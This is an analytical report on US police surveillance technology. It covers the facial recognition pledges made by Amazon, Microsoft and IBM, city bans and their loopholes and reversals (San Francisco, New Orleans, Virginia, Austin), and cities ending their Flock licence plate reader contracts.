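Congress had not passed a national law on police facial recognition by early December 2026. When the companies made their promises, Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would have restricted federal officers' use of the technology and banned its use with body cameras (Michigan Public, 2020). That bill failed. Other members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a moratorium on government use, including in March 2023, when they reintroduced the bill (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023).

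US lawmakers reintroduced a bill to restrict biometric surveillance on 25 September 2026. The bill would stop federal agencies acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some federal grants to states depend on matching bans (Mills, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, 2026). Agencies could use such systems only if Congress explicitly authorised them (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). A narrower bill from February 2026 would ban facial recognition at two immigration agencies, ICE and CBP, and require the deletion of data collected for it (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

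Cities and some states have passed their own restrictions, but these would not satisfy Microsoft's original condition, and it is not obvious which federal law would. A law that allowed police to use facial recognition with a warrant might count as "grounded in human rights", and Microsoft would then be free to start selling. The company would make that judgement itself, about a law it had helped to shape. Crockford and Takei complained in 2021 that technology companies had spent millions lobbying Congress for rules quite different from those that civil rights groups wanted. When Amazon announced its pause, Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future had called it a "public relations stunt" and predicted that the company would spend the year improving its software, then lobby for friendly rules so that it could profit. She has so far been wrong about the return to selling, at least.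 With no federal law in place, both companies have kept their restrictions for more than six years.

### Who supplied the police instead

The three companies were never major suppliers to US police. Microsoft had no police departments as customers, and Amazon's known business was small. Orlando's police department, one of only two in Amazon's pilot programme in 2018, ended its test that June (Detrick, 2018, *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*). Amazon has never published a full count of its police customers, so there may have been others.

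Most police forces that used facial recognition bought it from specialists, who made no such promises. Detroit's police had used a system from one of them, DataWorks Plus, since 2017. Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* reports that they had spent an estimated $1.8 million on facial recognition by 2021 and used it in 117 investigations in 2020. A false match in an earlier Detroit case had contributed to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The police chief blamed poor detective work, not the software, and the department tightened its oversight but kept the system.

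Clearview AI grew much faster. The company copies photographs from websites and social media, and lets police search them for a face. In January 2020 the New York Times reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview in the previous year, and that its database held over three billion images. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that by March 2023 the database had grown to 30 billion images and US police had run nearly a million searches. The figures for agencies and searches came from Clearview, which benefits from appearing widely used.

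Clearview's growth shows that police could still get facial recognition after the promises. Police may not have turned to Clearview because Amazon and Microsoft had turned them away, since it already had hundreds of police customers before June 2020. It also offered a ready-made collection of faces, while Rekognition required police to supply their own photographs to search. On the day he made Microsoft's promise, Smith said the companies' decisions would be less effective if others did not follow, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. Police were still relying on the technology in 2026, when the ACLU filed lawsuits in Maryland and Florida over arrests that followed false matches, as Mills reported.

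### Kept, broken or too vague to judge

Microsoft has kept its promise, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, and has extended it in some respects. Amazon's record depends on which version of its promise one uses. No public evidence establishes that Amazon broke the version in its terms, although Forrest's allegation would change that if a court upheld it. Amazon fell short of the broader promise it announced, because its terms allowed police uses that the announcement had appeared to rule out. IBM's promise was too vague to judge on its wording, but IBM did not keep it in the sense that earned the company praise in 2020.

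Of the four tests, the promises did best at lasting. Amazon's one-year pause was in its seventh year by December 2026, and Microsoft's refusal was just as old. It is doubtful that they stopped much police use, because Microsoft had none to stop and Amazon has not said how many departments lost access. Fight for the Future's Caitlin Seeley George told FedScoop that the trouble with relying on Amazon was that it could "decide the barriers of what their word means". Amazon only had to edit a web page to allow an exception, whereas a city council normally has to vote in public to allow one to its own ban.

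The promises' greatest weakness was that police could still get facial recognition from specialist companies, which supplied them before, during and after the announcements. None of the companies that made promises offered to review arrests or investigations in which police had already used its software, or said what would happen to any face data that police had stored with it. Amazon's terms leave stored faces under the customer's control, so a department that lost the right to search its collection in June 2020 could still have kept the collection.

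## City and state bans on police facial recognition

By May 2024, 21 US cities or counties and Vermont had voted to prohibit police use of facial recognition, according to a trade association's count cited by MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post. Several of these bans let police keep getting results from elsewhere. New Orleans and Virginia reversed their bans within two years, even though loosening a ban normally takes a public vote, which ought to make bans hold better than suppliers' promises.

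### How San Francisco wrote its ban

San Francisco was the first US city to ban the technology. Its Board of Supervisors passed the ordinance by ten votes to one in June 2019, and it took effect in July without the mayor's signature. The ordinance, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), mostly sets out how city departments must seek approval for cameras and other surveillance equipment. Departments cannot seek approval for facial recognition, because the board found that its danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits".

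The ban applies to every city department, board, commission and official, but not to private companies or state and federal agencies that work in the city. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology and that the ordinance would obstruct their work.

Departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or information obtained from it. The ordinance defines the technology as any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify people by their faces. The ban covers information because a police department that owns no software could otherwise email a photograph to a neighbouring force that does. A department that receives a match without asking for one does not break the law, as long as it logs the match in an annual report. Across the bay, a committee of the City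 of Berkeley (2019) recommended adding "request" to the list of forbidden acts, to rule out such requests more directly.

The ban has no end date. A separate provision of the ordinance lets departments use surveillance technology without approval when someone's life is in immediate danger. That exception probably does not cover facial recognition, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

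The ban's original wording also covered phones and software with built-in facial recognition. In December 2019 the supervisors voted unanimously to let departments keep such products if they need them for something else, cannot delete the feature and do not use it. The amendment, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), also limited the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The police department treats asking another force for a search as a violation, although a literal reading of the amendment would allow an officer to use a match that another force had produced on its own software. That reading would also leave the exception for unrequested matches with little purpose.

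Enforcement is the weakest part of the ordinance, which sets no fine. People affected by a violation can sue to make the city comply, but they must first give it written notice, and they cannot sue if the department corrects the violation within 30 days. This process would work against a camera system that a department had failed to remove, but a face search takes minutes, so there may be nothing left to correct by the time anyone complains.

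In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy on it. The facial recognition ban was still in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' code in November 2025, but the board itself may pose the next threat to it. In July, Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that the supervisors were about to consider a large bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

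### Portland's extension to private businesses

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020. Besides prohibiting police use, it added a chapter to its code (*Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*) that bans private use in "places of public accommodation", such as shops and restaurants. Businesses and agencies may still use the technology where they need it to comply with federal, state or local law, as border officers do at the airport.

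The extension closes a gap in most bans, which still let a shop run facial recognition on its customers and call the police about a match, giving them a name they didn't search for. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reported that businesses fought the measure hard. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000. The Portland Business Alliance wanted exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, and the state's bankers wanted to be able to give police evidence about robberies.

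### Where the main bans stand

Cities rarely announce that a ban is still in force, so "presumed" in the table means a ban has no known repeal and no recent confirmation.

| Place | Adopted | Whom or what it restricted | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | June 2019 | City departments | Amended in 2019 and 2024; in force in November 2025 |
| California | October 2019 | Facial recognition in police body cameras | Expired in January 2023 |
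| Boston | June 2020 | City agencies | Presumed in force |
| Austin, Texas | June 2020 | City employees | Presumed in force |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City agencies and businesses open to the public | Presumed in force |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | City officials and agencies | Partly repealed in July 2022 |
| Minneapolis | February 2021 | City departments | Presumed in force |
| Virginia | 2021 | Local police | Repealed in July 2022 and replaced with rules |

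Milwaukee's more recent ban came from the police department rather than from a law. In *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, Blake (2026) reported in September that the city's police no longer use the technology.

### Searches by other agencies

In early 2021 The Markup examined 17 bans and found that officials in six of the places said police could still get facial recognition results. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that "another government entity" operates, and the bans in Boston, Madison (Wisconsin) and Alameda (California) have similar language. Madison's police said they could also use facial recognition that businesses provide. In Massachusetts, Easthampton police thought they could take results from other agencies but not from businesses, while Northampton's police chief thought her department could take them from both.

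Some of these officials may have been wrong about their own laws. Chad Marlow of the ACLU said that Northampton's ban does not allow this, because it forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time. In each of the six cities someone admitted to a loophole, but that does not show that officers used it. Pittsburgh's councillors knew about the gap in their ban. Ricky Burgess, who voted for it under protest, told them that the city was already using facial recognition through the state and called the bill "window dressing".

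San Francisco and Austin provide better evidence of use, since both ban police from using facial recognition results as well as the software itself. MacMillan found that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban began. Officers sent requests about robbery, assault and stabbing suspects to a regional intelligence centre and to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. The department said the requests were unauthorised and broke the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences. The department would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

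Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, believed the real number was higher. He said that officers commonly sent neighbouring forces flyers with a suspect's picture, knowing that someone might run it through facial recognition and send back a name. The police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In at least one case, in 2020, the regional centre responded to a bulletin with a match for a man suspected of firing a gun. The police said that several officers had already recognised him. Such a practice would be hard to prosecute because the ordinance allows unrequested results, and a flyer asking for help identifying someone is not obviously a request for a face search.

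In Austin, officers received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb with a Clearview AI account. Six followed explicit requests between May 2022 and January 2024. Austin officers shared the name of a Leander officer who could run searches, and one detective wrote to him saying the robbery unit had made the referral. Some searches appeared to find the right person, and at least one man identified this way was later charged with aggravated assault. Austin's police said that nobody in authority had approved the searches and promised to review them. The city told a local television station that it had been unaware of the complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

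These numbers are small next to those in Detroit, where police had no ban to work around and used facial recognition in 117 investigations in 2020. The Austin searches that the Post found come to about seven a year over the period of the emails. San Francisco's five searches all took place in 2020 and 2021, an even lower rate.

The comparison is only rough. Detroit's police counted their own investigations, while the figures for San Francisco and Austin are minimums based on what officers disclosed or wrote in emails. One investigation can also involve several searches. Detroit has fewer people than either city but more violent crime, and it had already paid for its own system. Nobody has published the number of searches in San Francisco and Austin before their bans, which would be the best comparison. Even so, hidden use would have to be many times larger than known use to close the gap,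 so the bans probably reduced searches considerably.

San Francisco's searches became public because the city's ordinance requires police to list their use of surveillance technology in an annual report. Austin's became public only through records requests and confidential sources. A reporting requirement does not stop officers from breaking the rules, but it gives outsiders a way to check compliance, something Amazon and Microsoft never offered.

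In June 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on a Department of Homeland Security plan to give local police the facial recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. The plan may further test the bans. A city ban that exempts other governments' technology, as Pittsburgh's does, might not prevent the city's officers from accepting the federal technology.

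### New Orleans from ban to live alerts

For years, New Orleans police said they did not use facial recognition. In November 2020, the local news site The Lens revealed that they had been sending facial recognition requests to the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. Police superintendent Shaun Ferguson said he had not known that his department had access to the technology. A month later, the city council voted 6–1 for a ban, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020).

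The ordinance covered the practice that had caused the scandal. Officials could not access facial recognition or information derived from it, and they could use such evidence from elsewhere only if nobody in the city had requested it or known it was being produced. It also banned predictive policing, devices that imitate phone masts, and software that tracks people by features such as clothing. But the council had removed most of the approval and reporting requirements from the original draft, which left fewer ways to check whether police obeyed.

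In 2022 Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration wrote a bill to reverse New Orleans's ban, The Lens reported. By then an election had replaced most of the council. On 21 July the council voted 4–2 to let police ask the state police for face matches when investigating certain violent crimes, according to the magazine Governing. The 39 listed offences included murder, rape, stalking and battery of a police officer, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops*.

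Insurance Journal also wrote, incorrectly, that police would need a judge's approval. Two opponents of the bill, JP Morrell and Lesli Harris, had proposed an amendment to require it, but the amendment failed on a tied vote. Two weeks later they tried again with a separate ordinance, and the judges of the criminal court objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. The council removed the requirement and passed the rest unanimously, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Police had to report their requests to a council committee every quarter, with information about each suspect and any arrest, and could not use the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults.

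The 2022 rules let police submit a picture of a suspect after a crime, but still prohibited using facial recognition for surveillance by scanning passers-by. Yet live scanning began that same year. Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer, operates a network of about 5,000 cameras. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) counts more than 200 with facial recognition. When one of these matched a passer-by to a watch list, the system sent an alert to officers' phones. The arrangement played a part in dozens of arrests before the Washington Post exposed it in May 2025.

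Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the city's police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, the pause at first covered only the district that includes the French Quarter and became citywide a few weeks later. Police still used Project NOLA's cameras that May in a manhunt for ten escaped prisoners.

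Kirkpatrick then asked the council to change the law. A proposed ordinance would have made New Orleans the first US city with a formal live facial recognition programme, according to Bolts, which covers local politics and criminal justice. One of its backers withdrew it on 21 August, according to Action Network's campaign letter *Stop Ordinance 35,137*. In September the council put off a decision, and it eventually declined to authorise the system.

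New Orleans police kept using facial recognition during the pause, at least for a while. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU article, describes emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained through records requests. In November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still sending Project NOLA photographs of people they wanted to find. That month the network's owner told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Wollenweber said he had found no order telling officers to stop. When he complained, the department replied that sending in a photograph did not count as "use" of facial recognition.

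The ACLU campaigns against the technology, but the emails are specific, and the department's reply did not deny that officers had sent the photographs. The records stop in November 2025, so Stanley's belief that the practice continued into 2026 is an inference. New Orleans failed the first of the four tests twice. The 2020 ban followed years of use that the council had known nothing about, and officers still had working accounts after the 2025 pause. Between the ban and the pause, the council replaced the broad prohibition with a narrower one, which Project NOLA's alerts violated from the start.

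### Virginia's reversal and California's sunset clause

Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and lifted the ban in July 2022. According to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), the replacement rules share several protections with those in New Orleans. Under both sets of rules, a match alone cannot justify an arrest or a search warrant. Supervisors must review each search beforehand, and police must record where the picture came from and which case it concerns. Police may not use the technology for surveillance.

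A year is a short time in which to learn a ban's effects. The association, which represents companies that sell security technology, describes two cases from Virginia's debate. In one, a murder at a cash machine in Falls Church remained unsolved during the ban, even though the police had photographs of a suspect. In the other, before the ban, facial recognition helped to clear a man whom a witness had wrongly identified as an attacker, and who had been in jail elsewhere at the time of the attack. Both cases are reasonable grounds for concern, but they do not show how many crimes went unsolved because of the ban or how many false leads it prevented.

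Unlike Virginia's ban, California's moratorium ran its full term. It prohibited facial recognition in police body cameras from January 2020 and had a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless it is renewed. Lawmakers did not renew it, and it expired on 1 January 2023.

A sunset clause changes which side has to win a vote. In New Orleans, supporters of police access had to assemble a majority in public, and they ended up accepting a list of crimes for which police could use facial recognition and a duty to report. In California, supporters only needed a renewal of the ban to fail. When the ban expired, the choice returned to police departments with no new rules. Lawmakers who expect a technology to improve have good reason to schedule a review, but they could keep the ban in force until they vote on its replacement. Two New Orleans council members argued for roughly this in 2020,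 saying the city should ban facial recognition until it had a comprehensive policy or the technology became more reliable.

### Did crime and lobbying cause the reversals?

In May 2022 Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* attributed the retreat to a surge in crime and increased lobbying by developers. Crime clearly influenced the debate in New Orleans, which led the country in murders halfway through 2022. The mayor and police pressed for the change as killings rose.

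Rising crime doesn't work well as a general explanation, though, because the timing often doesn't fit. Murders in the United States rose by almost 30% in 2020, the year Boston, Portland, Austin and New Orleans passed their bans. Most cities that had bans at the time kept them through the next two years, when murder rates remained high. New Orleans police asked for live alerts in 2025, after murders there had fallen sharply. Rising crime seems to have given supporters of facial recognition a better argument without determining whether they succeeded.

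The evidence on lobbying is thinner. The Security Industry Association openly supported replacing bans with rules, but that does not show it changed any votes. Companies and business groups lobbied hard in Portland and lost. In New Orleans, the most visible pressure came from inside the city government, which wrote the bill, and from the police department, which had used facial recognition for years before the ban and wanted it back.

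A change of personnel may explain as much as either. Most of the New Orleans councillors who ended the ban were not those who had passed it. Jason Williams, who helped draft the original ordinance and argued for it as a councillor, had become the city's chief prosecutor by 2025. According to ASIS International, he was then in talks with the council about revising the rules on facial recognition. Two clear reversals are too few to separate the effects of crime, lobbying, elections and police habits. But the New Orleans case suggests that a ban is less secure when the police still want the technology and another agency is ready to supply it.

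### The police case for access

Police argue that a ban makes them ignore evidence they already have. At the New Orleans hearing in July 2022, Sergeant David Barnes described two cases in which facial recognition might have helped. In the first, detectives obtained a picture of a suspected serial rapist during the ban but identified him much later, through DNA, after he had abducted and raped another victim. In the second, they had an image of an important witness to a shooting by a police officer but could not identify the person.

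Officials add that a match is only a lead. John Thomas, the city's director of public safety, said that it "cannot get you any arrest warrants" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Ferguson had earlier compared it to publishing a suspect's photograph, which also leads people to name the wrong person. Police cited tests by the US standards agency NIST, in which the best algorithms were 98% to 99% accurate overall, with differences between racial groups too small to detect.

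Civil liberties groups reply that the promised benefits are unproven. A coalition including the privacy organisation EPIC (2022) told New Orleans' council that there was no demonstrated effect on crime. Barnes' cases do not settle the dispute, because supporters chose them and nobody knows whether a search would have returned the right name. San Francisco's five unauthorised searches found nobody and some of Austin's found someone, but both sets are too small to estimate how often a search helps.

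The tests also measured algorithms under controlled conditions. MacMillan explains that the outcome of an investigation can depend on picture quality and on a person who may have to choose one face from dozens of candidates. By May 2024, at least seven innocent people, six of them Black, had sued over wrongful arrests in which facial recognition played a part. Rules that treat a match as a lead are meant to prevent such arrests, but they work only if officers look for independent evidence. Outsiders can seldom check whether they did, because police reports rarely mention the technology and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it.

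Opponents also worry that police will find new uses for a system once they have it. In 2022 Eugene Green, who sponsored New Orleans' reversal, said that police policies on accuracy and on which crimes qualified were adequate safeguards, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The live alerts that began that year are strong evidence against him, and they undermine the argument that written limits are enough without enforcement from outside the department. They do not show that a total ban would have worked better, since the police had also used facial recognition secretly before there was any law.

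Defendants may need information about facial recognition searches long after police stop running them. Blake reported that cases involving facial recognition were still in Milwaukee's criminal justice system after the police had given it up. San Francisco's ordinance forbids departments to retain information obtained from facial recognition, but it does not require them to inform the people they had already identified that way. A department that deleted its old matches to comply could destroy the records those people would need to challenge an arrest.

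## Ending a contract for police technology

A city can stop its police from using a product without banning it, by cancelling the supplier's contract or letting the contract expire. This is often simpler than passing a law, but it applies to only one customer and one supplier.

When one customer drops a product, little may change elsewhere. Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-forecasting product PredPol in 2020, but its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept its other customers. SoundThinking, a company best known for its gunshot detectors, later bought part of the business.

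Flock Safety, which sells licence plate readers, lost far more customers in 2025 and 2026. These cancellations show more clearly what a city has to do to end a contract and how much of that process the supplier controls.

### Why cities turned against Flock

Flock's roadside cameras use AI to read licence plates and recognise a vehicle's make, model and colour, and police can search by these details. Police can also search a national network of cameras in other places, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). The network is a large part of what police pay for, and many residents object to it.

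Santa Cruz and several other Californian cities learned that the national network had been getting their data without their officials' knowledge, although state law forbids sharing such data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied having federal contracts. He later acknowledged that some of the company's statements were inaccurate and that it had run pilot programmes with two federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection. Flock says those pilots have ended.

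Misuse by police officers was the other main complaint. Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, cites a Washington Post investigation that found that more than 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, in some cases to track former partners. Some cities with no known misuse also ended their contracts. Tempe, Arizona, audited its system monthly and found none, but its mayor said that "the risk of misuse is too great".

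Flock tried to fix the problems by cutting its default data retention from 30 days to a week and requiring officers to give a case code when they search. Such changes have saved some contracts. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dunwoody, Georgia, renewed after negotiating extra safeguards. In Flagstaff, Arizona, the police limited sharing to two local agencies and halved the time they kept data, but the council ended the contract anyway. The mayor told NPR she had hoped tighter rules would be enough, until she saw that residents no longer trusted the company.

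### How many places have left

The highest published total comes from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland. TechSpot (2026) reported around early September that the group had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. San Diego left in November, adding to the total.

Other counts are much lower. The digital rights group EFF (2025) published one at the end of 2025. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, launched a database in August 2026 that included more than 100 places, according to *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026). Common Dreams (2026) cited a project called Ban Flock Cameras, and Gioino cited DeFlock, which also maps the cameras.

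| Who counted | Places | Period | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | At least 23 | February to December 2025 | Programmes ended, cancelled or rejected |
| Ban Flock Cameras | 82 | August 2021 to May 2026 | Terminated contracts |
| DeFlock | More than 90 | Up to 26 August 2026 | Moves to cancel or reject contracts |
| Institute for Justice | More than 100 | From January 2025 | Cancellations and non-renewals with any plate reader supplier |
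| Secure Justice | 214 | 2021 to August 2026 | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals |

Much of the difference between the two counts comes from timing. Secure Justice dated 165 of its 214 cases to 2026, leaving 49 for earlier years. Ban Flock Cameras counted 43 for roughly the same earlier years. In 2026, Ban Flock Cameras counted 39 more by May, and Secure Justice counted about 75 by the end of July. The two counts are fairly close until August, when cancellations roughly quadrupled.

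Different definitions explain some of the remaining differences between the counts. EFF and DeFlock include cities that rejected a proposed contract, which are not rollbacks because those cities had no cameras to switch off. The Institute for Justice covers every supplier, so its total should be larger than Secure Justice's for the same period, but it is smaller. The two groups presumably found different cases or disagree about which ones qualify.

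A place can also appear in a count while its cameras are still running. EFF listed Denver among the places that had ended, cancelled or rejected Flock, but reported in the same article that the mayor had extended the contract. Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew with Flock but were still negotiating with the company in September, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* dates each case by the vote, announcement or news report rather than by when the cameras were turned off.

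Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in February 2026. The 214 departures equal about 4% of that number, though the comparison is rough because Secure Justice also tracks other institutions. Flock told TechSpot that new city customers had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. It would not say how many new customers it had, and "non-renewals" may leave out cities that cancelled partway through a contract. The network does seem to have grown, with estimates of its size rising from about 90,000 cameras in December 2025 to more than 120,000 in August 2026.

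### What leaving involves

A city usually has to take six steps to leave, and the supplier has a hand in most of them.

| Step | Who controls it | What the city can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to stop | The city | Vote, or have the mayor or police chief order it |
| Give notice | The city, within the contract's terms | Cancel, or wait for the contract to expire |
| Switch off the devices | The supplier | Cover the cameras |
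| Remove the devices | The supplier or the city's own crews, depending on the contract | Take them down |
| Cut outside access | The city chooses the settings, and the supplier's software applies them | Turn off sharing |
| Deal with stored data | Mostly the supplier | Save evidence and request deletion of the rest |

The simplest way to leave a contract is to let it expire, as Austin did when its trial of Flock ended in July 2025. EFF warns that free trials can make leaving harder, because police may be relying on a product before the council first votes to pay for it. Whether a city can cancel early depends on its contract. Officials in Dayton, Ohio, and Evanston, Illinois, told residents they were not sure they could switch off or remove their cameras immediately, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*.

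Mountain View, California, designed its trial of Flock cameras to keep out-of-state agencies and immigration enforcement away from its data. Flock says each customer has "sole authority" over who receives its data, but an audit found that the system had not enforced the city's limits and that federal agencies had gained access. The city shut down all 30 cameras, and the council ended the contract days later.

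Data can be the hardest part to negotiate. Fortune (2026) reported that Flock's default terms grant it a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" licence, and that Boston's police department and the Massachusetts ACLU had demanded changes so that the department could restrict data sharing. A perpetual licence would outlast the contract. Los Angeles police said they did not renew their contract because Flock claimed to own the data.

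When a police department buys everything from one company, each of these steps depends on that company. The board that oversees the police in Berkeley, California, warned that when one supplier controls the hardware, software and data storage, a single problem can disable several police systems at once (Berkeley PAB, 2026). The board was writing about outages and policy changes, but cancelling a contract could presumably do the same.

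### Cameras that stayed on

Evanston had the most trouble getting its cameras turned off. In August 2025, after a state audit found that Flock had given federal authorities access to residents' plate data in breach of Illinois law, the city ordered the company to shut down all 19 cameras. A public count of the system's activity never fell to zero after the order. Flock took cameras down, then put them back up without the city's permission. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras with plastic bags while it waited for Flock to remove them.

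Covering a camera with a bag is crude, but it doesn't require the supplier's cooperation. Dayton used bags too, in part because its police did not know whether the cameras were still recording. By then the city had found that it was sharing data for immigration enforcement, apparently by accident, and had spent $30,000 on an audit. Stieber reported that a Texas constable also covered cameras until Flock could collect them. Covering a camera stops it from collecting new images but doesn't remove those the supplier already holds.

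In late October 2025, Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated its 16 Flock cameras and took them down, according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025). A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more without telling the city, because of an old work order that should have been cancelled when the account was closed. Flock itself reported the installation to Cambridge, which called it a material breach and terminated the contract. At a council hearing, a Flock lobbyist said that the company had uninstalled the two cameras and that nobody had accessed their data, according to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*, which leaves open whether the cameras had recorded any.

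In Eugene, Oregon, officials told Flock in October 2025 to turn off 57 cameras. In early December Ky Fireside, a resident who had campaigned against the cameras, found on a public web page that the system was still collecting data. It had recorded nearly 8,500 plates in the previous 30 days, all after the order. A single camera could easily record that many, about 280 a day, so the figure fits the city's finding that at least one camera had stayed on and does not suggest that the whole network was still running. Eugene ended its contract on 5 December, and its police auditor opened an investigation. Flock did not respond when The Record asked for its account.

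Fireside said the city could not control when the cameras were on because Flock had not built that control into the system. In Eugene and Cambridge, carelessness explains the known facts at least as well as defiance. But a city is exposed to both if it cannot switch off a device or check for itself that the device is off. Eugene found its active camera only because Flock published a count and a resident kept checking it.

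### San Diego's quick shutdown

San Diego's exit went much more smoothly. On 16 November 2026, its council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police's permission to use Flock's readers on 500 streetlights. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators handling the shutdown had lost access. That Friday, Flock confirmed it had "deactivated and disconnected" its services. These details come from a San Diego Union-Tribune article reprinted in *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) by PANA, an immigrant rights group that had campaigned for the shutdown.

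The city kept anything that police had saved as evidence and was working with Flock to erase the rest. Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, agreed to remove them at no cost. The city had been paying the two companies $2 million a year, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026).

A San Diego ordinance requires the council to review police surveillance technology every year, and the council can then withdraw its approval. The review was due in December, but the council president brought it forward after news that the police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. The department said its policy allowed this and that it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that three council members who had backed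 Flock in 2025 changed sides in the weeks before the vote, two of them after the news about the tracking. That gave opponents enough votes to override a veto, though the mayor had already said he would not veto the decision.

The shutdown may not last, because San Diego has shut off streetlight cameras before and later installed new ones. About a decade ago it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight sensors, which its sustainability department promoted as a way to track traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and began using the footage in 2018. After protests, the city shut down the whole camera system in late summer 2020. Its contract with Flock dates from 2023, so police were without streetlight cameras for about three years. The new network was smaller but could also read plates and search for vehicles. In November 2026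 the council also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, but it left dozens of other police surveillance technologies in place.

### When the mayor disagrees

Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of Flock's contract in 2025, but Mayor Mike Johnston extended it anyway. Council member Sarah Parady objected that he had done so "with no public process". The effect of a council's vote against a contract depends on the council's legal control over contracts, which varies from city to city.

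On 25 November 2026, the city council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, voted 8–3 to override the mayor's veto of a ban on license plate readers, according to The Providence Focal's *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). The cameras had been off since August and the contract had ended two weeks before the vote, so the ban's effect is to prevent the city from signing another contract with Flock or a similar supplier. The mayor had proposed keeping plate readers under stricter rules.

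Providence, Rhode Island, was still undecided in early December. Its council had voted 9–3 for a ban, one vote short of the ten needed to override a veto. News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026) reported that Mayor Brett Smiley had promised a veto but had not yet issued it. The city had 60 Flock cameras, according to The Providence Focal's *Providence, New Bedford Split Over Flock Camera Bans as Mayors Push Back* (2026). A veto would keep the cameras running unless their opponents gained another vote.

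State governments have also intervened. In late August 2026, Florida barred plate readers from state highways, and the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock. Several Florida sheriffs then ended their contracts, and many of them gave up all their cameras, not only those on highways. El Paso and several smaller places in Texas also ended their contracts.

### Replacing Flock with a rival

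Denver eventually replaced Flock with Axon, which is best known for Tasers and police body cameras. When the council in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, decided not to renew its contract with Flock, it gave the police 120 days to find a supplier that offered more control over access to data. The mayor stressed that the city was "not against the technology".

Whether this is a failure depends on why the city left. Fitchburg objected to how Flock shared data, and a supplier with better controls could solve that problem. Parady had called Denver's system "mass surveillance", an objection that also applies to Axon's cameras. Cambridge said it would evaluate plate readers thoroughly before deciding what to do next, and Eugene's police chief still supported them after his department dropped Flock. Tempe announced that it would not look for another supplier.

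Breached.company (2026), a security blog, describes cities moving from Flock to Axon, but none of the main counts shows how many have done so, so it is unclear how common replacement is. The blog argues that state laws restrict the technology more effectively than cancellations do. New Hampshire, for example, requires police to delete plate data within three minutes unless it matches an active investigation. Police can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they can't build a history of everyone's movements, whichever company supplies the camera.

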